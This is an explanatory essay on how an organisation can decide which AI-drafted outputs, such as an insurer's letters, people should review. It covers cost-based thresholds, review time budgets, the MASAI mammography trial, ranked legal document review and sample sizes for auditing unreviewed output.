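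These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and newer models would do better. Better models would not reduce the sample sizes needed, though, because those depend only on the arithmetic. An insurer that checked 200 letters, found no faults and compared 20 candidate thresholds could certify an error rate of 3.0% at best, which is higher than its current average of 2%.

Shen also tried the science thresholds on the misconception questions. All five models tested this way exceeded the 20% limit, by between 1.3 and 30.6 percentage points. An insurer that certified a threshold on routine letters could also exceed its limit if it used that threshold for appeals.

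### Separate thresholds for each group

A threshold can fail for some groups even when the sample includes all of them. In *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, Vangala and Navya (2026) trained one inexpensive model to sort news articles by topic in 16 languages spoken in Africa. For each article, the system listed every topic that its threshold allowed. If the list had exactly one topic, the system used it as the label. Otherwise, it sent the article to a person. The threshold was supposed to keep the true topic on the list at least 90% of the time, so that at most 10% of articles would get a wrong automatic label.

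When Vangala and Navya set a single threshold using data from all the languages, the list included the true topic for 90.2% of articles overall but only 77.5% of Somali ones, because the languages with more data and more confident predictions dominated the calculation. Setting a separate threshold for each language brought the rate to between 89.1% and 91.0% in every language.

| Somali articles | Single threshold | Separate threshold |
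|---|---|---|
| True topic on the list | 77.5% | About 90% |
| Sent to a person | 9.5% | 42.9% |
| Automatic labels that were correct | 79.5% | 94.4% |

With the single threshold, about 19% of all Somali articles received a wrong automatic label, nearly twice the promised maximum of 10%. With a separate threshold for Somali, about 3% did. This is well below the maximum, so the method sends more Somali articles to people than necessary to keep the promise. Across all languages, the share of articles sent to a person rose only from 6.6% to 10.1%.

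The single threshold did worst on languages missing from the training data. In a second test, the system sorted tweets into three kinds of sentiment. With the single threshold, it labelled 9.3% of Oromo tweets on its own and got 33.8% of those right, about the same as guessing. With a separate threshold, it sent 96.8% of Oromo tweets to a person.

Vangala and Navya conclude that 100 to 200 labelled examples per language are enough. That may be true for a limit of 10%, but with 100 examples, the share of lists containing the true topic still varied from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. To be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%, an insurer would need to check at least 299 letters in each group and find no faults.

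*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule isn't optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposed a different threshold for each class. The insurer had such errors when all its letters scored 0.98 but 11% of the appeal letters were faulty. At a $100 loss, an insurer using a single threshold of 7.1% would release every appeal letter unread, because each one's risk appears to be only 2%. If it measured the two groups separately, it would send all 1,000 appeal letters to reviewers, because 11% is above the threshold.

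### Releasing, reviewing or withholding

The insurer can also discard a doubtful draft and have a person write the letter from scratch. Suppose this costs w in labour and the writer makes a serious mistake with probability h, so the expected cost is w + h × L. Reviewing the draft costs c + p × (1 − d) × L, because the reviewer misses some faults. Writing by hand is cheaper when

p > (w + h × L − c) / ((1 − d) × L)

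If we assume w is $30 and h is 0.1%, and ignore false alarms, the insurer has two thresholds for each size of loss.

| Loss from a faulty letter | Release below | Write by hand above |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 7.1% | 84% |
| $2,000 | 0.36% | 4.5% |
| $50,000 | 0.014% | 0.5% |

Reviewers get the letters between the two thresholds. If every faulty letter costs $2,000, the insurer sends the 5,000 safest letters without review, reviews the next 3,000 and has people write the 2,000 riskiest. If every faulty letter costs $50,000, it reviews the 5,000 safest and has people write the rest.

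When reviewers miss more errors, review is worthwhile over a narrower range of risk, with a higher minimum and a lower maximum. At a $2,000 loss and a detection rate of one third, the insurer should review only letters with a risk between 0.75% and 2.0%. If the detection rate falls below 16%, review is never the best option.

A score doesn't have to be accurate everywhere for the threshold to work. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes this point about Chow's rule for yes-or-no questions. If handing over a question is a fifth as bad as an error, the system should answer yes when the probability of yes is above 80%, answer no when it is below 20%, and otherwise ask a person. The answer is the same whether the probability is 88% or 96%. The insurer should therefore concentrate its checks on letters with scores near the thresholds.

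MAPIE's *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, an example in a software library's documentation, sets both thresholds from data. An AI judge estimates the probability that each answer is hallucinated. Software accepts answers that score up to 0.40, rejects those that score at least 0.50, and sends the rest to a person. On test data, 92.3% of the accepted answers were sound, 88.0% of the rejected ones were hallucinated, and 7.7% of all answers went to a person. But the judge's scores are simulated, and half the answers are hallucinated. If 2% of the insurer's letters were faulty and scores followed the same simulated pattern, the software would reject about 1,400 letters, only 175 of them faulty. The insurer needs to test its upper threshold at its own error rate before it discards drafts automatically.

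### Ranking when review hours are fixed

An insurer can't always make every check that would save more than it costs. With 400 reviewer hours a month, for example, it can check only 4,800 letters. It then no longer needs a threshold. It can rank letters by the expected saving per minute of review, which is p × d × L divided by the time the check takes, and check them in that order until the hours run out. At a $2,000 loss, 5,000 letters qualify for a check under the cost rule, so 200 letters with a 1% risk go out unchecked, although checking each would have saved $14 on average.

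This ranking isn't always optimal when checks take different amounts of time. Suppose a reviewer has ten minutes left. Checking one letter would take six minutes and save $60, and checking each of two others would take five minutes and save $45. The six-minute check ranks first because it saves the most per minute, but it leaves no time for another, and the two shorter checks would save $90 together. Finding the best combination is known as the knapsack problem. For thousands of short checks, the ranking comes very close to the best answer.

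Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that the ranking should also depend on whether a reviewer can repair the error. Their formula is

Review value = risk × repairability × impact / cost

The test used 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims. Half had known errors added, such as a changed number or an overstated conclusion. The reviewer could check 20% of the answers, or 144. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by review value both selected almost only wrong answers, but about 43 of the errors selected by risk alone were repairable, compared with about 102 for review value. After repairs, 88.1% of the wrong answers remained with risk alone and 71.6% with review value.

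These numbers come from constructed errors and fixed repair rules, and no person reviewed anything. Under those rules, every altered number can be repaired, but no overstated scope or mismatched conclusion can. Park and colleagues set the formula's repairability ratings by hand, and the ratings follow much the same pattern, which gave the formula's ranking a built-in advantage. When they raised the ratings' two components by 0.2, the advantage disappeared (88.8% remained, against 88.1% for risk alone). The formula's cost term was the same for every answer, so the experiment's main comparison didn't test that part of the formula.

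Ranking by review value also left the more serious errors uncorrected. When Park and colleagues weighted each remaining error by its assumed impact, ranking by risk alone left 54.9% of the total, while ranking by review value left 66.8%. The errors with the highest impact were the hardest to repair, so multiplying by repairability moved them down the list.

Repairability is probably the wrong factor for the insurer. Park and colleagues give credit only for correcting a wrong answer, not for stopping it. But a reviewer who holds back a letter with an unfounded reason for refusal has prevented the harm, even if a specialist then has to rewrite the letter. The chance that the reviewer notices the fault matters more, and the cost rule already includes it as d.

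### Counting the reviewer's own errors

The certified thresholds limit errors only among outputs that nobody reads. Members also receive the letters that reviewers pass or change, and some of those are wrong. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, include both. READY is their method for testing whether an AI system and its reviewers are reliable enough together. If s is the automatic share, a is the accuracy of the released outputs and h is now the accuracy of the reviewed ones, then

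Reliability = s × a + (1 − s) × h

Researchers tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. They assumed that reviewers would get 90% of cases right. Since the answers released without review were always less accurate than that, no threshold could raise reliability above 90%. To reach 95% with these reviewers, an organisation would need an AI that was more accurate than they are.

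Chatrath and colleagues chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A system qualified if the lower confidence bound on its reliability reached the target. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.5% and 72.8%. With a target of 76%, people had to review 29.6% of cases for Sonnet 5 to qualify and 39.2% for GPT-5.4. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.60).

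The amount of review at a single target is a rough measure, however, because some systems stated only a few levels of confidence, which left few thresholds to choose from. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five levels and could meet the target only by sending every case to a person. Across a range of targets, only 46% of the thresholds that barely reached the target still met it on the new cases, compared with 95% when Chatrath and colleagues aimed five percentage points higher.

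The study's biggest weakness is that nobody reviewed the cases, so the 90% reviewer accuracy is an assumption. When Chatrath and colleagues lowered it to 80%, the average share of cases needing review rose from 53% to 76%. They also used the same figure for every case, although the cases that a system is unsure about may be harder for people too. For each system, they report the lowest reviewer accuracy at which it would still qualify, which was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 89.0% for GPT-5.6-Luna. An organisation can compare these minimums with the measured accuracy of its own reviewers.

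Review can make outputs worse. Suppose the insurer's reviewers read the 5,000 safest letters, ten of which are faulty. They catch seven, but at a false alarm rate of 5% they also wrongly flag about 250 sound letters. If their edits introduce errors into more than seven of those 250, more faulty letters go out than if nobody had reviewed them.

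## Reading more outputs or reading fewer with more care

When review hours are fixed, the insurer also has to decide how long reviewers should spend on each letter. Suppose it has 10,000 reviewer minutes a month, about 167 hours. Reviewers could read all 10,000 letters for one minute each, or 2,000 of them for five minutes each. Assume that they catch 33% of faulty letters in one minute and 70% in five, and that a risk score places 60% of the faulty letters in the riskiest fifth. (The score in the threshold calculations was better and placed 80% there.)

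| Policy | Faulty letters read | Faulty letters caught | Faulty letters sent out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every letter for one minute | 200 | 66 | 134 |
| A random fifth for five minutes | 40 | 28 | 172 |
| The riskiest fifth for five minutes | 120 | 84 | 116 |

Reading a random fifth of the letters does worst because reviewers see a fifth as many faulty letters, and spending five times as long on each only about doubles the detection rate. It would beat reading everything only if a one-minute read caught less than 14% of faults, a fifth of the 70% caught by the longer read.

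Reading the riskiest fifth does better if that fifth contains enough of the faulty letters. If it contains a share s of them, reviewers catch 0.7 × s of all faults, compared with 0.33 when they read everything for a minute. The break-even share is therefore

s = 0.33 / 0.7 = 47%

or 94 of the 200 faulty letters. Under the bell-curve model used earlier, a score needs an AUROC of about 0.71 to reach this share. In the tests by Alves and Vermeersch, token probabilities were that good only when averaged over the answer alone.

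The break-even share depends heavily on how many faults a quick read catches. If reviewers caught half of all faults by spending one minute on each output, the riskiest fifth of outputs would have to contain 71% of the faults.

Reading fewer letters also produces fewer false alarms. The riskiest fifth contains 1,880 sound letters, so a 5% false alarm rate produces 94 false alarms. Reading every letter would produce 490, assuming the rate stays at 5% when reviewers hurry.

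### Where the next minute helps most

The insurer can vary the time spent on each output instead of choosing between one minute and five. Search theory studies how to divide limited effort among places where a hidden object might be, a problem Koopman took up in *The Optimum Distribution of Effort* (1953). The solution is to spend each minute where it adds most to the chance of finding something.

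This requires knowing how the chance of detection grows with time. Search theorists often assume, as Iida (1984) does, that after a given effort in the right place the chance of success is 1 − e^(−a × effort), where a measures how effective the search is. For the insurer's letters, a version with a ceiling fits both assumed detection rates:

d(t) = 0.74 × (1 − e^(−0.59t))

Here t is the reading time in minutes, and the ceiling of 0.74 allows for faults that no amount of reading would expose. The first minute adds 33 percentage points to the detection rate, and the next four minutes add about 18, 10, 6 and 3 points.

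If every letter is equally risky, reviewers should give each one the same time. Moving the fifth minute from one letter to an unread one loses 3 points on the first and gains 33 on the second. Srivastava, Carli and colleagues (2010), in *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues*, prove that equal time is best for any number of identical tasks, provided each extra minute helps less than the one before.

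When risks differ, the riskier letters should get more time, but not necessarily all of it. In the example, 6% of the 2,000 riskiest letters are faulty, compared with 1% of the other 8,000. A fifth minute on a risky letter has a 0.19% chance of catching a fault that the first four minutes missed (6% × 3.1 points). A first minute on a safer letter has a 0.33% chance of catching a fault (1% × 33 points), so five minutes is too long to spend on each risky one.

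The split is best when a little more time would be equally useful on either kind of letter. A risky letter is six times as likely to be faulty as a safe one, so with this curve it should get ln(6) / 0.59, or about three, more minutes of review. The budget allows about 3 minutes 26 seconds for each risky letter and 24 seconds for each safe one. Reviewers would catch 89 faulty letters and miss 111, which is five fewer than they would miss if they spent all their time on the riskiest fifth. If some faults do more harm than others, the same calculation works with expected loss in place of the chance of a fault.

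### Checks that need a minimum time

Those five extra catches depend on reviewers being able to find errors in 24 seconds. In that time, they might notice a wrong name, but they couldn't open the member's plan and find the clause the letter cites.

For a check like this, reviewers catch almost nothing in the first minutes and the detection rate then rises quickly, so the curve is S-shaped. A reviewer's expectations can also produce this shape. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (Srivastava, Surana and colleagues, 2013) models a person who gathers noisy evidence and must make a decision when time runs out. In such a model, a reviewer who starts out believing a letter is sound needs a good deal of contrary evidence before calling it faulty, and is unlikely to gather enough in the first few seconds.

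With an S-shaped curve, equal time for everyone can be a bad policy even if all the letters are equally risky. The 2010 paper on decision queues proves that the best policy gives some tasks equal time and drops the rest. If T is the total time, the number of tasks to do is the m that maximises

m × d(T / m)

Suppose all 200 faulty letters cite a plan clause that doesn't exist. A reviewer who spends four minutes looking up the clause catches 90% of these errors, and one who spends less time catches none. Spending one minute on every letter would therefore catch nothing. Spending four minutes on each of 2,500 randomly chosen letters would catch 45 of the 200, and spending five minutes on each of 2,000 would catch only 36, because the fifth minute exposes no more errors.

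Shortening the lookup helps far more than dividing reviewers' time better. If software opened the plan at the right clause and cut each check to one minute, reviewers could check all 10,000 letters and catch 180 of the faults.

### A randomised trial of reading by risk

The strongest evidence on matching reading effort to risk comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading guided by AI.

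*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which AI gave each screening examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each examination that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one read each of the others.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
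| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |

Radiologists found 29% more cancers in the AI-supported group (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings. The number of false alarms hardly changed.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, because finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that radiologists missed fewer dangerous ones. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a screening that found nothing and before the next one, or within two years of the last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. That is 12% fewer, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more.

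MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The margin was 20%, and the upper end of the confidence interval, 18%, falls just inside it. The trial therefore gives good evidence that nearly halving the readings didn't raise interval cancers by more than 20%, but it doesn't establish that they fell.

The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have surfaced within two years, the two numbers should have been much closer. Chance may explain part of the gap, and some of the extra cancers may have been growing too slowly to cause trouble before the next screening, or ever. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade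 cancers that had not yet invaded surrounding tissue, which is reassuring, but invasive cancers of the lowest grade rose from 67 to 100.

### What carries over from mammograms to letters

Besides setting how many radiologists read each image, the AI in MASAI marked suspicious areas on images that scored 8 or more. Radiologists could turn on the marks after their own reading. They also saw the risk scores, which the researchers hoped would make them more alert to cancer in high-risk images and less inclined to recall women with low-risk ones. The trial can't separate the effects of the marks and scores from the effect of varying the number of readers.

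Radiologists were told to recall every woman with a risk score in roughly the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of that group.

All the savings came from removing second readers. At least one radiologist still read every image, and Gommers told The ASCO Post (*Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*) that AI-supported screening still requires this. The closest equivalent for the insurer would be to have one reviewer read every letter and a second read the riskiest 7%. MASAI provides no evidence for sending the safest letters out unread. It also doesn't show how many hours radiologists saved, because the researchers counted readings and didn't time them.

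The AI also scored images it had not made. A language model that scores its own letter may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error, as the experiments with repeated answers showed.

How well a risk score performs can depend on which errors researchers use to test it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* applied the version of the AI used in MASAI to past screening results from Norway. The system gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening but to only 45.0% of the interval cancers. Some interval cancers may not have been visible at screening, so no score could have picked them out. Even so, an insurer that tests its score only on faults reviewers have already caught could badly overestimate how many of the faults they missed are in the riskiest fifth.

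### Ranked review of legal documents

Lawyers have long compared reading every document with reading a selection. In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over documents relevant to the other's requests, and finding them can mean searching hundreds of thousands of emails. Software can learn from lawyers' decisions on some documents and rank the rest by likely relevance, so people read only those near the top. The usual measures are recall, the share of relevant documents found, and precision, the share of selected documents that are relevant.

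*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) compared the two approaches on 836,165 documents from the energy company Enron. Two teams used software to handle five requests for documents between them, and their members read an average of 1.9% of the collection per request.

| | Partial review with software | Exhaustive manual review |
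|---|---|---|
| Recall | 76.7% | 59.3% |
| Precision | 84.7% | 31.7% |

The difference in precision was far too large to be due to chance, but the difference in recall wasn't statistically significant. Exhaustive review had higher recall on two of the five requests.

The comparison probably overstates how well the software performs. Grossman and Cormack chose two of the 11 teams in the exercise because they expected those two to do best, and one was from Cormack's university. Teams could also appeal the manual reviewers' decisions to a senior lawyer, and these appeals changed the answers used for scoring. Nobody read the whole collection, so the exhaustive results are estimates from the samples of about 7,000 documents per request that the manual reviewers read. The results show that a well-run partial review can match or beat exhaustive reading, though a typical one may not.

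The university team's reviewers read the selected documents quickly, spending an average of 22 seconds on each of about 12,500 documents and three seconds on each of another 50,000. The team's good results therefore support choosing documents well, but they are not evidence that a five-minute read is better than a one-minute read.

Grossman and Cormack looked at 211 relevant documents that manual reviewers had rejected and judged that 65% of the rejections were plain mistakes and only 4% were debatable. In one of the plain mistakes, the request was for documents about destroying documents, and the writer said they had been "shredding" until 11 that morning.

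### When people undo the ranking

A good ranking is of little use if reviewers reject the relevant documents it finds. In 2026 the law firm Redgrave compared two ways of searching 45,004 documents from lawsuits over opioids. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that a generative AI tool found 88% of the relevant documents and took 18 hours of one lawyer's time. A team of 24 people using older ranking software found 64% and took 1,123 hours.

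In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) object that these figures come from different tasks. Every document the AI tool selected counted as found, but a document the older software selected counted only if a reviewer also judged it relevant. They recalculated recall for both methods under both rules.

| | Generative AI tool | Older ranking software |
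|---|---|---|
| Every selected document counts | 88% | 97.2% |
| A reviewer must also judge it relevant | 59.5% | 64% |

The 97.2% is less impressive than it looks, because the older software selected 34,409 documents, about three quarters of the collection. The reviewers who then read them rejected roughly a third of the relevant ones. The team's own quality check put recall at 100% because it could not detect relevant documents that reviewers had wrongly rejected.

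*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) gives the general rule that the recall of a series of steps is the product of each step's recall. If a keyword search finds 70% of relevant documents, ranking keeps 80% of those and manual review keeps 75% of the rest, the whole process finds 42%. The insurer's targeted policy also catches 42% of faults (60% × 70%).

Legal reviews often set a target such as 80% recall, and some parties write the target into their agreements, according to *Goldilocks* (2021). An insurer whose reviewers catch 70% of the faults in the letters they read could not reach 80% recall even by having them read every letter.

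The legal figures measure agreement with one expert, who was himself unsure of some answers. Cameron reports that after seeing the AI's reasoning on documents he had rejected, the expert changed his mind about ten of them. He may have corrected himself, or the AI's reasoning may have misled him. It is much harder to judge whether a document is relevant than whether a letter states the right deductible. Cormack and Grossman also have a stake in the argument, because they developed a rival method which, after training on only 2,000 reviewer decisions, they found to be about as effective as the AI tool.

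### Whether AI drafting still saves time after review

The lawyer's 18 hours in the Redgrave study don't include checking the documents that the AI tool selected. The tool's recall and precision imply that it selected about 10,000. Reading those at the human team's pace would take between 250 and 330 hours, many times the lawyer's 18 but less than a third of the team's total. This check would leave fewer irrelevant documents but also cut recall to 59.5%. The comparison omits the price of the software because its maker, Relativity, declined to tell Cormack and Grossman what it charges for use beyond the basic allowance.

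Review can use up all the time that AI drafting saves, especially for short texts. Suppose that writing a text by hand takes w minutes, checking an AI draft takes r minutes, and a share q of drafts is so poor that somebody has to start again. Drafting with AI saves time only if r + q × w is less than w, or

q < 1 − r / w

If the insurer's letters take 30 minutes to write and five to check, AI saves time as long as fewer than 83% of drafts need rewriting. For a message that takes two minutes to write and one to check, the limit is 50%.

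Doctors' replies to patients are often that short. They averaged about 55 words in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), which used an AI judge to compare AI drafts with good replies that clinicians wrote to 300 real patient messages. When three small models received only basic instructions, on average 7% of a draft's content matched the clinician's reply, and the draft covered 26% of that reply. Clinicians would have to delete nearly all of such a draft and write about three quarters of the reply themselves.

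Training the models on 144,000 earlier conversations raised the share of the draft that matched the clinician's reply from 7% to 15%, but the drafts then covered only 16% of that reply. The models were particularly bad at asking patients for more information, and a clinician has to think through the case to add a missing question.

These figures probably exaggerate how much clinicians would edit in practice. A clinician may be happy to send a sound draft that differs from what they would have written, and larger models may produce better drafts. Seegmiller and colleagues also estimated the editing from the texts rather than timing clinicians. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) has no timings either. Clinicians judged that drafts from two hospital-managed systems would need less editing than those from Epic, a supplier of medical records software.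 The comparison covered only 51 messages and left open whether better drafts reduce clinicians' workload. To find out, a hospital would have to time whole replies with and without drafts, including the time clinicians spend reading drafts they then discard.

An organisation also has to count the errors that get through. Writing all 10,000 letters by hand would cost the insurer $300,000 at the assumed $30 each. Reviewing AI drafts for five minutes each costs $50,000, and rewriting the 630 that reviewers mark adds $18,900, for a total of $68,900. AI drafting therefore saves about $231,000 a month before software costs. But 60 faulty letters go out, compared with ten if people writing by hand make a serious mistake in 0.1% of letters. If each faulty letter costs more than about $4,600, the 50 extra ones cost more than AI drafting saves.

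## Sampling unreviewed output and measuring the reviewers

The figure of 60 faulty letters a month assumes that 2% of drafts are faulty and that reviewers catch 70% of them. A real insurer would have to measure both rates. It can estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of letters, and the detection rate by slipping letters with known faults into the reviewers' queue.

### Errors that come with high confidence

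Suppose reviewers read the 2,000 riskiest letters and the insurer releases the other 8,000 unread, expecting 40 of them to be faulty. Then the model starts, with high confidence, putting the wrong appeal deadline in 200 of the 8,000. Reviewers see none of these letters, so the log of caught faults looks the same as before. The insurer may learn of the error only when members complain that their appeals were late.

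*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) calls such errors "unknown unknowns" and gives the example of an image classifier that confidently labels a white dog as a cat. Similar errors can easily occur in insurance letters, because plan documents give ordinary words special meanings. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested the model DeepSeek V4 Flash on 456 questions without the definitions needed to answer them. The model's stated confidence and the disagreement among ten answers were both poor at separating wrong answers from right ones, with AUROCs of about 0.62. When the missing definition gave a common word a new meaning, stated confidence did slightly worse than guessing (AUROC 0.46).

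Programmed rules can catch some confident errors. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) used them to find mistakes in video analysis that ranked as high as the 94th percentile of the model's confidence. But rules find only the kinds of error that somebody anticipated. To find the others, the insurer has to give every released letter some known chance of being checked, including those with the highest scores. Auditors shouldn't see the scores, because a high score could make them less careful.

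### How many letters to check

If 1% of released letters are faulty, the chance that n random letters are all sound is 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. An insurer that checks 299 letters and finds no fault can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. If it wants to allow for one fault, it needs the n at which

0.99ⁿ + n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ < 0.05

which is 473. Allowing for two takes 628.

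The insurer has to choose its sample size in advance. If it checks 299 letters, finds one fault, and then reads another 174 hoping to pass with one fault in 473, it gets two chances to pass. With a true error rate of exactly 1%, it would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

Many good systems also fail when the sample is small. If the true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, the chance of finding no fault in 299 letters is 22%. For the system to have about a four in five chance of passing, the insurer would need to check 2,000 letters and allow up to 12 faults. At $5 a letter, that would cost $10,000 instead of about $1,500.

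These sample sizes hardly depend on how many letters the insurer sends, unless the sample is a large part of the total, so a rule such as "audit 1% of output" is a poor one. For 10,000 letters, it gives a sample of 100, which is too small to show that the error rate is below even 2.9%. For a million letters, it gives a sample of 10,000, which may be far larger than necessary.

When a sample of n items contains no errors, the upper 95% limit on the error rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons for samples above 30. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations could still have a death rate of 3%.

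The limit is deliberately pessimistic, so it shouldn't be used as an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds when people combine such limits, and that comparisons based on them can be incoherent. Suppose auditors find no faults in 100 Spanish letters and none in 300 English ones. The limits are 3% and 1%, but the audit gives no reason to think the Spanish letters are worse.

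Developers' guidance can be imprecise about sampling error. Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations* gives, as an example of a good safety criterion, that a content filter flags less than 0.1% of 10,000 outputs for toxicity. This allows up to nine flags, and a system with a true flag rate of exactly 0.1% would meet the criterion 46% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.1%, the limit would have to be four flags. The criterion also counts only what the filter flags, so a person would still have to check a sample of the rest.

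### Correcting for auditors' mistakes

Auditors miss faults too. If they catch 70% of them, a true error rate of 1% looks like 0.7%. The number of letters they need to check without finding a fault then rises from 299 to 427, because 0.993⁴²⁷ is just under 5%.

False alarms distort the result much more. With a detection rate d and a false alarm rate f, auditors will mark a share m of letters, and the true error rate is

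p = (m − f) / (d − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. The insurer's reviewers mark 6.3% of letters, with d at 70% and f at 5%, so p is (6.3 − 5) / (70 − 5), or 2%. If f were 4%, the same marks would imply an error rate of 3.5%, and if it were 6%, an error rate of 0.5%. When faults are rare, a small mistake about the false alarm rate can make the estimate badly wrong.

Having a second person recheck every letter the auditors mark is safer. If this removes all the false alarms and no real faults, f is zero and the insurer can divide the confirmed rate by d. A confirmed rate of 1.4% then gives an error rate of 2%. A moderate error in d now has a limited effect, since a true detection rate anywhere from 60% to 80% would put the error rate between 1.8% and 2.3%.

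### Dividing the sample among kinds of letters

A simple random sample may include very few of the letters that matter most. In stratified sampling, the insurer divides the letters into groups and draws a separate random sample from each.

In this example, a tenth of the letters in each of the three risk groups from the threshold calculations could cause a $2,000 loss, and the rest could cause a $100 loss. Under the cost rule, reviewers read the 2,000 riskiest letters and the 300 medium-risk letters that could cause a $2,000 loss. The insurer releases the other 7,700 unread and audits 600 of them. It could divide the 600 in several ways.

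| Released letters | Number | In proportion to size | Best for the error rate | Best for the expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk (0.2%), $100 loss | 4,500 | 351 | 245 | 132 |
| Low risk (0.2%), $2,000 loss | 500 | 39 | 27 | 292 |
| Medium risk (1%), $100 loss | 2,700 | 210 | 328 | 176 |

To estimate the error rate as precisely as possible, the insurer should make each group's sample proportional to N × √(p(1 − p)), where N is the group's size and p its expected error rate. To estimate the expected loss instead, it should multiply that product by the loss per faulty letter, which moves almost half of the sample to the 500 letters where an error would lose $2,000.

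The best division lowers the standard error of the estimated error rate only slightly, from 0.28 percentage points with a simple random sample of 600 to 0.26. That division also depends on the insurer's guesses about p, which an audit exists largely to test. A group that looks safe gets few checks, so a wrong guess about it could go unnoticed for months. Setting a minimum sample for each group prevents this. Showing that each of the three groups has an error rate below 1% would take at least 897 letters (3 × 299).

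The insurer must also weight the results by group size. Suppose the loss-based sample has no faults among the 132 letters, three among the 292 and two among the 176. Five faults in 600 letters is 0.83%, but this overstates the overall rate because the auditors checked a far larger share of the small group. Applying each group's fault rate to all the letters in that group gives about 36 faulty letters in 7,700, or 0.47%.

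Confidence may not be the best basis for the groups. In *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues had three language models grade how relevant documents were to searches, then compared those grades with people's. For every model and all three document collections, the grade itself was a better predictor of whether the model was right than the grade's token probability. Sampling by grade required up to 85% fewer human checks to estimate agreement. By analogy, the insurer might learn more by grouping letters by whether they approve or refuse a claim than by score.

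### Pinterest's weighted samples

An auditor can also give every item its own chance of selection instead of forming groups. The image-sharing company Pinterest does this every day to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. Such content is so rare that a simple random sample would contain very little of it.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the method. Each item gets a weight based on its number of views and a risk score s from a safety model:

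Weight = viewsᵛ × (sᵍ + ε)

The exponents v and g control how strongly views and risk affect selection, and ε is a small number that gives even items with very low scores a chance. A language model then judges whether each selected item breaks the rules. To undo the deliberate tilt towards risky items, the calculation divides each item's views by its chance of selection, q:

Estimated share = Σ (views of violating items / q) / Σ (views of all sampled items / q)

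Using the risk score to choose items raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 in three policy areas. If the safety model gets worse, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased, because the calculation divides by each item's actual chance of selection.

Suppose the insurer gives each of the 5,000 safest letters a 1 in 50 chance of an audit and each of the next 3,000 a 1 in 10 chance, which makes about 400 audits. Each faulty letter found in the safest group then represents 50 faulty letters, and each one found in the other group represents 10. If auditors find two faulty letters in the safest group and five in the other, the estimated total is 2 × 50 + 5 × 10 = 150 faulty letters.

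This works badly for rare, confident errors. If the safest group contains ten faulty letters, the audit will find none of them in 82% of months, and the estimate will be zero. In the other months the estimate will be at least 50, so it is right on average but wrong every month. Pinterest reduces this problem by sampling 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy area, but Dobi and colleagues still warn that a few heavily weighted items can move the daily figure. An insurer with a few hundred checks should set a fairly high minimum chance of selection.

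Pinterest's figures also depend on the language model's judgements. On test sets labelled by specialists, the model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers'. People recheck a random subsample of its daily labels. The company can apply the Rogan–Gladen correction but prefers to leave the main figure uncorrected and monitor the model's error rates separately. When violations are rare, false alarms could make up much of the reported level even if their rate is low, so changes over time are probably more trustworthy than the level.

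### Combining AI ratings with a few human ones

An AI checker can rate all 10,000 letters cheaply, but it makes systematic mistakes. People can measure those mistakes on a random subsample and subtract them:

Estimate = AI's average over all outputs + average of (human rating − AI rating) in the subsample

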